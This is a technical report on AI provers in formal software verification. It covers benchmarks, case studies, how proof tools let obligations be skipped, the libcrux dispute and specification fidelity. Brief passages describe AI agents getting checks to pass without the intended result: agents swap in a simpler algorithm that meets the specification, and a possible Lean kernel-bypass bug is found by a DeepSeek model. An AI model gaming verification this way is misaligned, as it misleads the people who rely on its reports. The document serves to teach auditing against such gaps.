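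Closing proof obligations used to require a specialist. Fan and colleagues had language models write VeriFast annotations for 303 C functions, and the verifier accepted 31.4% of the results. They attribute 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of this type of verifier, such as its syntax and memory rules, rather than to faulty logic in general. The best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far behind the current frontier.

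### AI provers on small programs

AI provers have improved quickly on Verina, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests. For the proof part, a system gets the program and the specification and must prove that the program meets the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, May 2025) reported that the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, completed the proof for 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. A specialized prover reached 11.2%, and the best result rose to 20.1% when models could revise their proofs up to 64 times using Lean's error messages.

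That December, Shanker's *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (2025) reported that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, had resolved 183 of the 189 tasks. In March 2026, the much smaller model in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, which anyone can download, proved 68.8%. In May, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reported 100% for the company's system, Aleph. By October, EasyProver had also resolved all 189, using a general-purpose Anthropic model with no additional training.

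"Resolved" covers both proofs and refutations. Aristotle's 183 resolved cases consisted of 160 proofs and 23 refutations, so counting only proofs would give 84.7%. In the 23 refuted cases, the reference program didn't meet its specification, even though at least two people had reviewed every Verina task and the reference programs had passed tests that covered every line of their code.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes one of these cases, a program that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the specification requires the one that appears first in the list to come first in the result. Harmonic blames the specification's handling of ties, but the refutation establishes only that the program and the specification disagree.

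Proof rates have also risen on other benchmarks. In January 2026, the best model that Xu and colleagues tried proved about 2% of the NTP4VC obligations in one attempt. In October, EasyProver proved 588 of 600 (98%). EasyProver also resolved all 77 tasks in *AlgoVeri*, where the model in *Goedel-Code-Prover* had proved 62% in March. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in another benchmark at a median cost of about a dollar each.

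Specialized models have lost their early lead to general coding agents. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), agents built on the general coding tool Claude Code did much better than the specialized Kimina-Prover, which solved 34 of 183 Verina tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that general agents without special proof tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 proof tasks from real Lean projects. Memorization of published proofs can't fully explain such results, because in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) an agent proved all 72 lemmas in a set that had never had Lean proofs, 90% of them at the first attempt.

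EasyProver does worse on code that is closer to what runs on a machine. Ganguly and colleagues had an agent write Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, translated these into Lean, and had another agent write statements about them. The translation adds obligations that textbook programs don't have, because numbers have a fixed size, any array access might be out of bounds, and every loop might run forever. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), but only 31% of explicit contracts.

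One of the failures was a merge sort with 66 lines of Rust and eight loops. The statement to be proved required only that the program never crash and always finish, not that its output be in order. EasyProver neither proved nor refuted it, so the program may well be fine, but it doesn't count as verified on this evidence.

### Whole repositories

Real verified software consists of many functions whose proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can handle these dependencies. It has 43 repositories in Lean, based on 30 Python projects and 13 projects in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. Together they contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

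In one of the benchmark's two modes, the agent gets working code and writes only the proofs. In the other, it writes both. People chose the functions' types and reviewed every specification, and the agent may not change the types or the specifications. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes. Ye, Lou and colleagues chose this strict rule because the code may violate a specification that is left unproved.

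GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs, and 25 when it wrote only proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and 10 respectively. Ten repositories remained unsolved by any agent in either mode. These scores may already be out of date, given how quickly scores on Verina rose, but the pattern of failures is still informative. When GPT-5.5 wrote both code and proofs, it proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but left 16 repositories unfinished. Nine of those had more than ten specifications left to prove, and these often depended on the same few missing invariants.

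Agents that finished a repository had usually built a library of shared lemmas. In 80 of the 82 successful runs, at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications. Specifications that needed a chain of four or more lemmas were much harder for other agents to prove than those that needed none. *VeriBase* (2026) tries to supply such lemmas in advance. Its agents proved 3,835 programming tasks in Lean and then extracted a general library of 3,239 theorems from them.

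Ye, Lou and colleagues found five cases in which agents that could write their own code replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 for the original code. The simpler versions were correct but less efficient, like division by repeated subtraction. If speed matters, the specification has to include it, or somebody has to check the algorithm separately.

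Vero also accepts an agent's proof that the supplied code violates its specifications, or that no code could satisfy them. For example, no code could satisfy a specification of division that omitted the precondition b > 0, because the remainder must be less than b and no natural number is less than 0. These proofs uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed while building the benchmark. They can't detect a specification that is satisfiable but requires the wrong behavior.

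### Production Rust, translated into Lean

Verification projects, unlike benchmarks, have to write their own specifications. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes one such project, funded by the Ethereum Foundation. The team worked on eight pieces of cryptographic code from systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Tools translated the Rust code into Lean, people wrote the specifications, and people and AI provers both worked on the proofs.

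The paper's main example is a function that computes how far to shrink a problem in the next round of a protocol. It subtracts one height from another and then takes the smallest of several limits. In February 2026, Aleph proved one theorem that the result never exceeds the permitted maximum and another that it never exceeds the distance to the final height. The second proof needed the precondition that the current height is greater than the final one, since otherwise the subtraction would go below zero. Aleph pointed out that the first proof didn't need this precondition.

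Four of the six theorems the team had stated about this function still contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, when the paper appeared in May. The paper's summary table lists six theorems under "What was proved," in a row that also covers work with a second translation tool. A reader who relies on the table alone could easily miss the four open obligations.

Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers reliably handled case splits, simple arithmetic and the routine steps that translated code requires. People still had to find loop invariants, prove some algebraic identities and decide what to assume about external components. Klaus and colleagues based these conclusions on two complete theorems and some informal experiments, which they acknowledge is a small sample.

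The finding about invariants, at least, has not held up well. By October, EasyProver was finding loop invariants for translated Rust without human help. One of its proofs is for a program that separately sorts the elements at even and odd positions in a list. The invariants track the exact lengths of two temporary lists to show that the final loop never reads past the end of either. The proof took 307 added lines for 67 lines of Rust, and the theorem covers only that the program finishes successfully and returns a list of the right length.

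### The liblzma project

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) deals with existing C code from liblzma, a compression library. The library is part of xz-utils, a package that many other programs depend on. The work uses the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), which supports proofs about C programs in Rocq.

In this project, agents write the proofs, while people write and review the contracts. An agent may add helper lemmas, but it may not change a definition, a theorem or a contract. If it concludes that a goal is unprovable as stated, it has to stop, explain why and propose one specific change. A person then decides whether to accept the change, and other agents repair any proofs it breaks.

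One case resembles the division loop with the weak invariant. The decoder reads a file in chunks, some compressed and some not, and contains a smaller decoder for the compressed ones. An agent had to prove that if the smaller decoder's output size was known but the smaller decoder wasn't ready to start, the next step could not be copying an uncompressed chunk. The invariant didn't rule out this combination. The agent read the C code and found that it could never occur, because only the path for compressed chunks put the smaller decoder into that state. The agent proposed a stronger invariant, and the person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved it. Agents then had to prove the new clause at nine places in the program that were supposed to maintain the invariant.

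The finished work covers 27 functions, 22 of them in the decoder itself. The largest function has 338 lines of C and a proof of 183,268 lines. It took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The team's records don't include how many hours people spent on reviews, and there is no comparison with a purely human project, so these figures don't show how much labor the agents saved.

People also had to ensure that the contracts described the real program. Each contract refers to a model, a simplified version of the function in Rocq. The team ran the C program, recorded its internal state at each call, and compared it with the model's results. The comparison led to six corrections before anyone started the corresponding proofs.

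The theorems establish memory safety and that if a function returns, its result matches the model, but they don't establish that it returns. They also apply to a modified version of the source code, in which the team rewrote the main decoding loop because VST doesn't support some of the jumps in the original. Somebody would have to show that the two versions are equivalent before applying the result to the library that people use.

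The project also found that the decoder can add zero to a null pointer when it receives no input. This is undefined behavior, meaning the C standard gives no guarantees about what happens. The proof's precondition excludes this call, so the function is proved even though the problem remains in the code.

### When the code or the prover changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. Suppose somebody speeds up division by first subtracting ten divisors at a time:

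```
while r >= 10*b do
    r := r - 10*b;
    q := q + 10
```

Adding this loop before the old one leaves the contract unchanged, and the old invariant works for both loops. But the new loop has its own preservation and termination obligations, which stay open until somebody proves them. The proofs about callers still hold, because callers depend only on the contract. Changing the contract could break those proofs too.

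A small edit can break a proof that should still work. Shlyakhtun and colleagues found that adding one clause to an invariant could change how VST arranged the remaining goals, breaking proof scripts written for the old arrangement. Their agents learned to write scripts that depended less on the exact form of a goal. Proofs for solver-backed verifiers can also be fragile, since a solver's search is hard to inspect when it fails.

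Some liblzma files took hours and up to 20 GB of memory to check, so the team used agents to make finished proofs faster to check. Most of the files the agents worked on became at least 30% faster to check.

Sometimes the program stays the same and the prover changes. Early in the Rust project, Klaus and colleagues could not use their tools and libraries together in one project until the maintainers coordinated, because each required a different version of Lean. Ganguly and colleagues had a similar problem with CLEVER, another benchmark, where only 143 of the 161 tasks carried over to their version of Lean. An old proof may still be valid for the old prover, but a team that has upgraded can no longer recheck it without repairing it first.

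AI provers should make such repairs less work. Shlyakhtun and colleagues cite a project in which OpenAI's Codex, under human supervision, repaired the proofs for a verified garbage collector after its design changed. A June 2026 presentation on Lean's website describes how Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, while engineers continue to optimize the Rust code for particular processors. The presentation says the proofs adapt to these rewrites and quotes Son Ho, who works on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is encouraging, but it comes from people working on the project and doesn't measure how often proofs break or how much work repairs take. Vero doesn't measure this either, and Ye, Lou and colleagues leave maintenance tasks to future work.

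A team can at least rerun the checker after every change and treat any failure as an open obligation. Klaus and colleagues plan to run AI provers automatically on every new `sorry`, so that human reviewers can see what is still open before they read the code.

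## Finding obligations that were skipped instead of proved

A `sorry` in a Lean project is easy to find by searching for the word, but other skipped obligations are harder to spot. One line in a build file can switch off the proofs for a whole module, and the checker will still finish without an error. An auditor therefore has to identify the obligations that the checker skipped as well as count those that failed.

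### Why proof tools let people skip obligations

Long proofs are much easier to write when steps can be postponed. Someone verifying the division loop might first check whether the invariant is strong enough to give the postcondition. They can admit the preservation obligation, try to prove the exit obligation, and return to preservation only if that proof succeeds. This way, they don't waste time proving that the loop preserves an invariant that is too weak.

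F\* programmers do this so often that the technique has a name. *Sliding admit verification style*, a page from the F\* project's wiki, recommends putting `admit()` after the part of a function the programmer is working on. F\* then accepts whatever comes after it. Once that part passes, the programmer moves `admit()` further down.

Programmers can also skip proofs to save time. Rocq's `-vos` compilation mode skips most of the proofs in the files a new file depends on, so work on the new file can start right away. According to the Rocq manual, this mode is only for development, and someone still has to check every file in the normal way at the end.

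Some assumptions stay in the finished work. If a program uses a processor's vector instructions, its proof needs a statement of what each one does. A proof about source code cannot establish how a processor behaves, so these statements have to be axioms. An admitted obligation is therefore not always a fault, but whoever judges the code has to know about it.

### What each tool reports

| Tool | Way to skip an obligation | What the tool reports |
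|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` in place of a proof | A warning where the `sorry` is; `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` for every theorem that depends on it |
| Lean | `axiom` | No warning; `#print axioms` lists the axiom by name |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` lists the statement as an axiom |
| F\* | `admit()` or `assume` | The option `--report_assumes` reports each use |
| F\* | Lax mode, or the setting `--admit_smt_queries true` | No failures, because F\* accepts the solver's obligations without proof |
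| Dafny | `assume` | A warning, unless the programmer adds `{:axiom}`; `dafny audit` lists it either way |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a lemma with no proof | No warning; `dafny audit` lists it |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume` | Nothing in the "Unproved" column; the detailed report counts these pragmas for each subprogram |
| SPARK | `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes code from proof | The detailed report lists the code as skipped |

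Some skipped obligations don't show up in the usual signs of success. In Lean, blue ticks appear beside a theorem even if a lemma it relies on contains `sorry`, according to the Lean manual. The warning appears at the lemma, which may be in another file. The command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it checks both direct and indirect dependencies. For an ordinary finished proof, it lists at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

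In Rocq, `Qed` rejects an incomplete proof, while `Admitted` declares the unproved goal an axiom, according to the Coq manual's chapter on proof mode. `Print Assumptions` lists the assumptions a theorem depends on, or prints "Closed under the global context" if there are none. According to the Rocq manual, it also reports when someone has turned off one of Rocq's checks, including the check that recursive functions terminate. With that check off, Rocq would accept a division function that calls itself forever on the same number.

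### What one false assumption does

Suppose a programmer is trying to verify the faulty division program, whose loop condition is `r > b`. The exit obligation is to prove that if r ≤ b, then r < b. The proof fails, and the programmer, who takes this for a weakness of the tool, adds the statement as an axiom. In Lean, it would look like this:

```
axiom le_to_lt (x y : Nat) : x ≤ y → x < y

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
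  absurd (le_to_lt 0 0 (Nat.le_refl 0)) (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

The axiom closes the exit obligation, so the checker now accepts a program that divides 15 by 5 and returns 2 with remainder 5. Since 0 ≤ 0, the axiom also implies that 0 < 0, which Lean can prove false. A contradiction implies every statement, so the theorem `anything` proves any proposition P. For example, P could be that the loop ends when b = 0, or that 17 = 5·0 + 0, which would be needed to verify a program that always returns (0, 0).

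The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual proves that 2 = 5 in the same way. Some people use this effect on purpose. The two-line file *admit.v*, in Debian's package of Rocq's standard library, declares a proof of `False` as an axiom and defines a command that uses it to close any goal.

In Lean and Rocq, a false axiom affects only the proofs that use it, and `#print axioms anything` would list `le_to_lt`. Verifiers that rely on an SMT solver give less warning. The solver proves a statement by assuming its negation and searching for a contradiction. If the other assumptions already contradict each other, the solver may find that contradiction and accept the statement even if it is false, and the programmer sees only that the remaining obligations have become easy to prove.

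Two placeholders can also contradict each other. The F\* wiki page warns against defining a function whose whole body is `admit()`. F\* passes this definition to the solver literally, and because the body doesn't mention the inputs, the solver can prove that the function returns the same result for all of them. Suppose someone writes this placeholder for division and admits a lemma that it meets the division specification. By the lemma, dividing 17 by 5 gives (3, 2) and dividing 15 by 5 gives (3, 0). But the definition makes these results equal, which implies 2 = 0. The page recommends declaring only the function's type, with `assume val`, so that the solver has no body to reason about.

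An admitted obligation can also be true. If someone admits r < b at the end of the correct division program, nothing false follows. The obligation is still open, though, and the success report looks the same whether the admitted obligation is true or false.

### The libcrux dispute

In 2026, a dispute about the cryptographic library libcrux depended on which proofs its developers had run. Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, appears as CE Labs in later versions of its critic's posts. It writes the code in Rust, translates it into F\* with a tool called hax, and proves there that it matches a specification.

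The argument was mostly about ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* announced that the company had "formally verified its correctness." The software's own description, Cryspen's *ML-KEM*, listed the generic code for the high-level algorithms as verified, along with field arithmetic, polynomial arithmetic and serialization in the portable version and the version for Intel's AVX2 vector instructions. It did not list the version for ARM's Neon vector instructions.

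The critic was Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications and proofs.

Some of the nine were serious. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The program then reused values that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read messages. In another case, the verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of passing the error on. Nobody had tried to verify the faulty code in these cases, so no proof had been skipped.

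The other four directly concern skipped obligations, and the clearest is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328 and compresses some of them to d bits before sending them. To decompress a d-bit number y, the receiver computes 3329·y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so the usual method is to add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing.

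Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* showed that the F\* specification added the wrong rounding constant, 1664. This is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct for the compression function just above because that function divides by 3329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the correct calculation is (3329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208, but the specification had (3329 + 1664) / 16, which gives 312.

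| d | y | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Symbolic Software's post slightly overstates the error. It claims the two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. That is true for the first four values, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

The Rust code that Cryspen shipped added the right number, but the specification had contained the wrong constant since its first version, in August 2024. The claim that the code's results match the specification's was therefore false, and an attempt to prove it should have failed. But a build file listed the module that links ML-KEM's encryption and decryption code to the specification under `ADMIT_MODULES`, so F\* accepted the module's obligations without proof. Cryspen's status document had "yes" for this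 module under lax checking, run-time safety and correctness.

Another error dates from the same day. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form and has to transform the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. The specification left out this step when computing one part of the encrypted message. The Rust code and the English comment above it both included the step. The formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake, but a marking on the function made F\* check the function only in lax mode, so nobody found the mismatch.

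The remaining ML-KEM error was a false lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, from a string of bytes. The lemma stated that every number the function returns fits in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the 1-bit version and forgotten to change the 1 to 12. Like `le_to_lt`, this assumption implies something false, in this case that 4095 is less than 2, and the function's main correctness lemma relied on it.

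The developer added this lemma in March 2025, in a change whose description included "remove admit." It replaced an open admission of a missing proof with a lemma that looked proved. But by default the build accepted "slow modules" without proof, including the one that contained this lemma. The lemma's proof script also had a branch that skipped every goal in lax mode. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic build that enabled the slow modules. The file's header gave its status as "Lax," while the status document had "yes" in all three columns.

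The last of the four was in the code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports a wrong specification for multiplication with AVX2 instructions, which made one of the axioms about those instructions false. F\* could accept every proof that used this axiom even if the code was wrong.

flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that openly sides with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code had its proofs checked, but doesn't explain how anyone measured this. According to the post, the build admitted all proofs for the Neon version, which phones use. Cryspen had not claimed in its description of the software that this version was verified, but a reader of the broader announcement would have had no reason to exclude it.

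### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's answer on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argues that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that everything else needs testing and review like any other software. On this view, bugs in platform-specific code and in the wrappers around verified functions are to be expected.

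Bhargavan supports this with the record of HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that support the generated code. This record is good, but it comes from one of the project's leaders and covers only the errors that somebody noticed.

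Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and invited people to look. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM findings the same day. The Rust code was correct in all three cases, so one could defend Bhargavan's statement. There is some independent evidence that the code is correct, because the blogger bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other libraries in about 10 million test runs and found no differences. But in his own account of HACL\*, Bhargavan counts errors in specifications as bugs. The proofs also didn't ensure that the Rust code was correct, because a mistake in the Rust version of the same function would have passed just as easily.

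The two sides also disagree about what the automatic builds did. According to Bhargavan, every proposed change "must reverify all the code" before it can become part of the library. This is hard to reconcile with the settings that Symbolic Software quotes. Perhaps the builds ran F\* on every file but let it admit the obligations in some of them. If so, the builds did less than most readers would have understood "reverify" to mean.

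Much of the dispute was about conduct. Symbolic Software went public within about two days of submitting its first fixes, and Bhargavan asked reviewers to be patient and to report security problems by email. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account, accused it of bad faith, and merged the same fixes four days later under the chief executive's name.

According to the flyingpenguin post, Cryspen had filed its own security advisories by late March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026), a public vulnerability record from August, confirms that new releases fixed several of the reported bugs. But Kobeissi's proposed advisories and the August record all concern unverified code. Cryspen does not seem to have publicly answered the four findings about specifications and proofs.

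Kobeissi has the stronger case on what "verified" covered. Bhargavan is right that a proof covers only the modules somebody proved, but this helps users only if they can find out which modules those are. Cryspen's status document listed the wrong status for at least two modules.

Kobeissi also compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure in both. The projects differ in how systematically they document the limits of their proofs, whether their automatic builds run the proofs, and how clearly they communicate what the proofs cover. In March 2026, Amazon's library adopted the ML-KEM code of another project, mlkem-native. That project publishes a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs, and asks readers to report any risk the document has missed.

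### An audit for skipped obligations

The libcrux errors suggest what an audit has to cover. It has five steps, and each one misses something.

1. Rebuild the project from a clean copy with every proof turned on. This means deleting saved results from earlier runs, removing lax markings, and looking for every setting that can switch proofs off. In Rocq, it means a normal build without `-vos`. For libcrux, such a rebuild should have exposed all three ML-KEM errors, because F\* would have had to prove false statements. It would not have exposed the false axiom about AVX2 multiplication, because a checker doesn't try to prove axioms. A Lean project full of `sorry` will also build, though with warnings.

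2. List every axiom and admitted item. In Lean and Rocq, `#print axioms` and `Print Assumptions` cover only the theorems that the auditor names, so the auditor has to name every theorem that the project advertises. For F\*, the auditor also has to search the build files. The list doesn't show whether an axiom is true, so someone has to read each one and, if it describes hardware, test it on a real processor. Preconditions don't appear in the list either. A division theorem that requires b > 0 can be free of axioms while its callers pass zero.

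It also helps to have the checker try to prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1, at several points in the program. If it succeeds at a point the program can reach, the assumptions there contradict each other. If it fails, an assumption may still be wrong. For example, if the faulty division program had contained `assume r != b` after the loop, the checker would have accepted it, but could not have proved 0 = 1 because r != b is consistent with r ≤ b.

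3. Compare the list with the published status. Each claim should correspond to a named theorem whose proof ran in the first step and whose axioms appear in the list from the second. This would have caught the "yes" entries for the admitted libcrux modules. In a large project, the comparison has to be automatic. Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, put the question to a project with 10,657 implications that it had shown to be true and 586,925 that it had shown to be false. Rute asked whether anyone had confirmed that all of them reached the independent checker. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the theorems express what people wanted.

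4. Run an independent checker. For Lean, `lean4checker` reads the compiled files and passes the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches proofs that entered the files without going through the kernel. For Rocq, `rocqchk` rechecks compiled files as a separate program, and with the option `-o` it also lists the assumptions. It has an `-admit` option of its own, so an auditor should look at the command that somebody ran as well as the result. Solver-backed verifiers generally have no equivalent, although running a second solver helps.

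These checkers only check what is in the compiled files. In a discussion among Lean users, Kudryashov and Rute (2025) consider a bug that an AI model from DeepSeek seems to have found. According to Rute, the proof passed in the editor, in the build and in `lean4checker`. Lean printed no warning about `sorry` and had never recorded the theorem, so the checker had nothing to reject. A newer Lean tool, `comparator`, closes this gap by starting from a trusted file that states the theorems to be proved. It checks that the submitted theorems match these statements exactly and use only permitted axioms, and it can run several independently written kernels. It cannot detect whether the trusted file states the wrong theorem. Lean's manual recommends `comparator` for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

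5. Repeat the audit at every change. Lean projects can store the expected output of `#print axioms` next to a theorem and make the build fail if the output changes, for instance because an updated library has brought in a new axiom. Counting the uses of `admit` is not a good substitute, since the change that introduced the false 12-bit lemma reduced that count.

An automatic build covers only the modules and settings that somebody configured, so the build needs a test too. One test is to add a false lemma, such as 2 = 5, to each module in turn and confirm that the build fails. The 12-bit lemma was in effect an accidental test like this, and it remained in libcrux for more than ten months before Symbolic Software reported it.

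## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose an audit of the division program finds a proof for every obligation and no unexpected axioms, but somebody has left r < b out of the postcondition. It now requires only a = b·q + r. A program that never divides anything can meet it for every input:

```
q := 0;  r := a
```

The only proof obligation is a = b·0 + a, which is true. When the program divides 17 by 5, it returns quotient 0 and remainder 17. The checker correctly accepts the program, because the fault is in the specification.

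Specification fidelity is how well a formal specification captures what people wanted. An audit for skipped proof obligations doesn't measure it, so it needs separate checks.

### Four ways to get a specification wrong

| Fault | Example for division | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak: some wrong answer satisfies it | a = b·q + r, without r < b | The checker accepts wrong programs |
| Too strong: some right answer violates it | a = b·q + r and 0 < r < b | No answer for 15 and 5 satisfies it, so the checker rejects the correct program |
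| Contradictory precondition: no input satisfies it | b > 0 and b < 0, written by someone who wanted to allow negative divisors and meant "or" | The checker accepts every program |
| Copy of the code: it restates what the program does | "Subtract b from r while r > b, and count the subtractions" | The checker accepts the faulty program, which divides 15 by 5 and returns 2 with remainder 5 |

Users usually notice when a postcondition is too strong, because a correct program fails to verify. The other faults in the table make proofs easier, so the checker gives no warning.

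A precondition can also be satisfiable but too narrow. If the precondition for dividing a by b requires a > b, the program can return anything for 3 divided by 5 and still be proved correct. Verifying the callers would expose this, since each call would require a proof that a > b.

A recursive definition in a specification may look like code without being copied from the program under test. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 164 programming problems by hand. About 40% contained a recursive function, and versions without one were longer and harder to prove things about. Deriving the definition from the program under test is dangerous because any mistake in the program then appears in the specification too.

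### What a proof can establish

A proof connects formal statements, so it can't start from an informal wish such as "share 17 sweets fairly among 5 children". Somebody could formalize the wish and prove that the specification is equivalent to the formalization, but the formalization might be wrong too. Lahiri concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. According to Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

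Proofs can still rule out particular faults. A single input that satisfies the precondition, such as 17 and 5, shows that it isn't contradictory. For division, one can also prove that no input has two acceptable answers. Suppose (q, r) and (q′, r′) both satisfy the full postcondition for the same a and b, and q is smaller than q′. Then q′ is at least q + 1, so

b·q′ ≥ b·q + b > b·q + r = a

But b·q′ can't be greater than a, because a = b·q′ + r′. So the two quotients are equal, and so are the remainders.

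The step from b·q + b to b·q + r uses r < b. Without that clause, dividing 17 by 5 has four acceptable answers (q, r): (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2). Anyone who tried to prove uniqueness for the weakened specification would soon find one of the extra answers.

A specification can allow exactly one answer that isn't the intended one. If a specification of division requires a + r = b·q with r < b, the quotient is rounded up, and the only answer for 17 divided by 5 is q = 4, r = 3. Uniqueness also isn't always desirable. A specification for finding a route through a maze should usually allow any route that works.

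Another check is to write a second specification and prove it equivalent to the first. For example, one could define q as the largest natural number for which b·q ≤ a, and r as a − b·q, which is equivalent to the original specification when b > 0. An error survives the proof only if it is in both versions, so the proof is much weaker evidence when one person or one model wrote both than when two people wrote them independently.

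### Acceptance, reference and fidelity

Published results for verified code often consist only of the share of programs that the checker accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates this into three levels: whether the checker accepts the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to a specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

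VCG's developers wrote a short test program for Dafny systems that keep the specification and the code in separate files. It passes a method if at least one of the method's postconditions names a predicate or function from the specification file. The test takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and needs no solver. They added it to VCG after finding that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted would fail it. In one, the specification file defined a correctness condition, but the method's only postcondition was that the result is not negative, so Dafny accepted code that returned 0.

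In their first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an older system in which a language model writes Dafny code, Dafny checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, including HumanEval, which has 164 short Python tasks. The model wrote ten programs per problem.

| Problem set | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
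|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is the example in the system's prompt, a method with no postcondition followed by a main program full of test cases. Dafny assumes during verification that these tests pass, and checks them only when the program runs. Verification therefore proved that most of the accepted programs terminate and stay within array bounds, but proved nothing about their results. The code itself was mostly fine, but the evidence for this comes from testing. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all samples passed the basic tests.

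The 1.9% needs careful interpretation, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, because a missing reference doesn't prove that a postcondition is empty. A division program whose postcondition states a = b·q + r and r < b would fail their test, because the postcondition names no predicate from another file. A program whose postcondition does name one would pass, even if that predicate is always true. The finding that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition is stronger evidence, but it comes from one model following one prompt, and the prompt's example had no postcondition to imitate.

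The second experiment used VCG, in which every verified component refers to its specification. This time the final programs were in Rust, and Vempaty and colleagues counted a program as fully verified only if every component was verified. They ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests. The problems came from MBPP-Rust and the LeetCode part of *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems with specifications, Rust programs and proofs.

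| Problem set | Attempts | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A test can fail even when the specification is correct. The translation from Dafny to Rust could have changed the program's behavior, the code connecting the program to the tests could be wrong, the program could have timed out, or the expected answer could be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause.

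Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that did pass the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's checks on their specifications' preconditions and postconditions. Most of the others seem to be correct programs with proofs of the wrong statement. A wrong specification still matters to a caller, who may rely only on it, and to whoever changes the code later, because the checker could accept a new mistake.

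### Trying the postcondition on right and wrong answers

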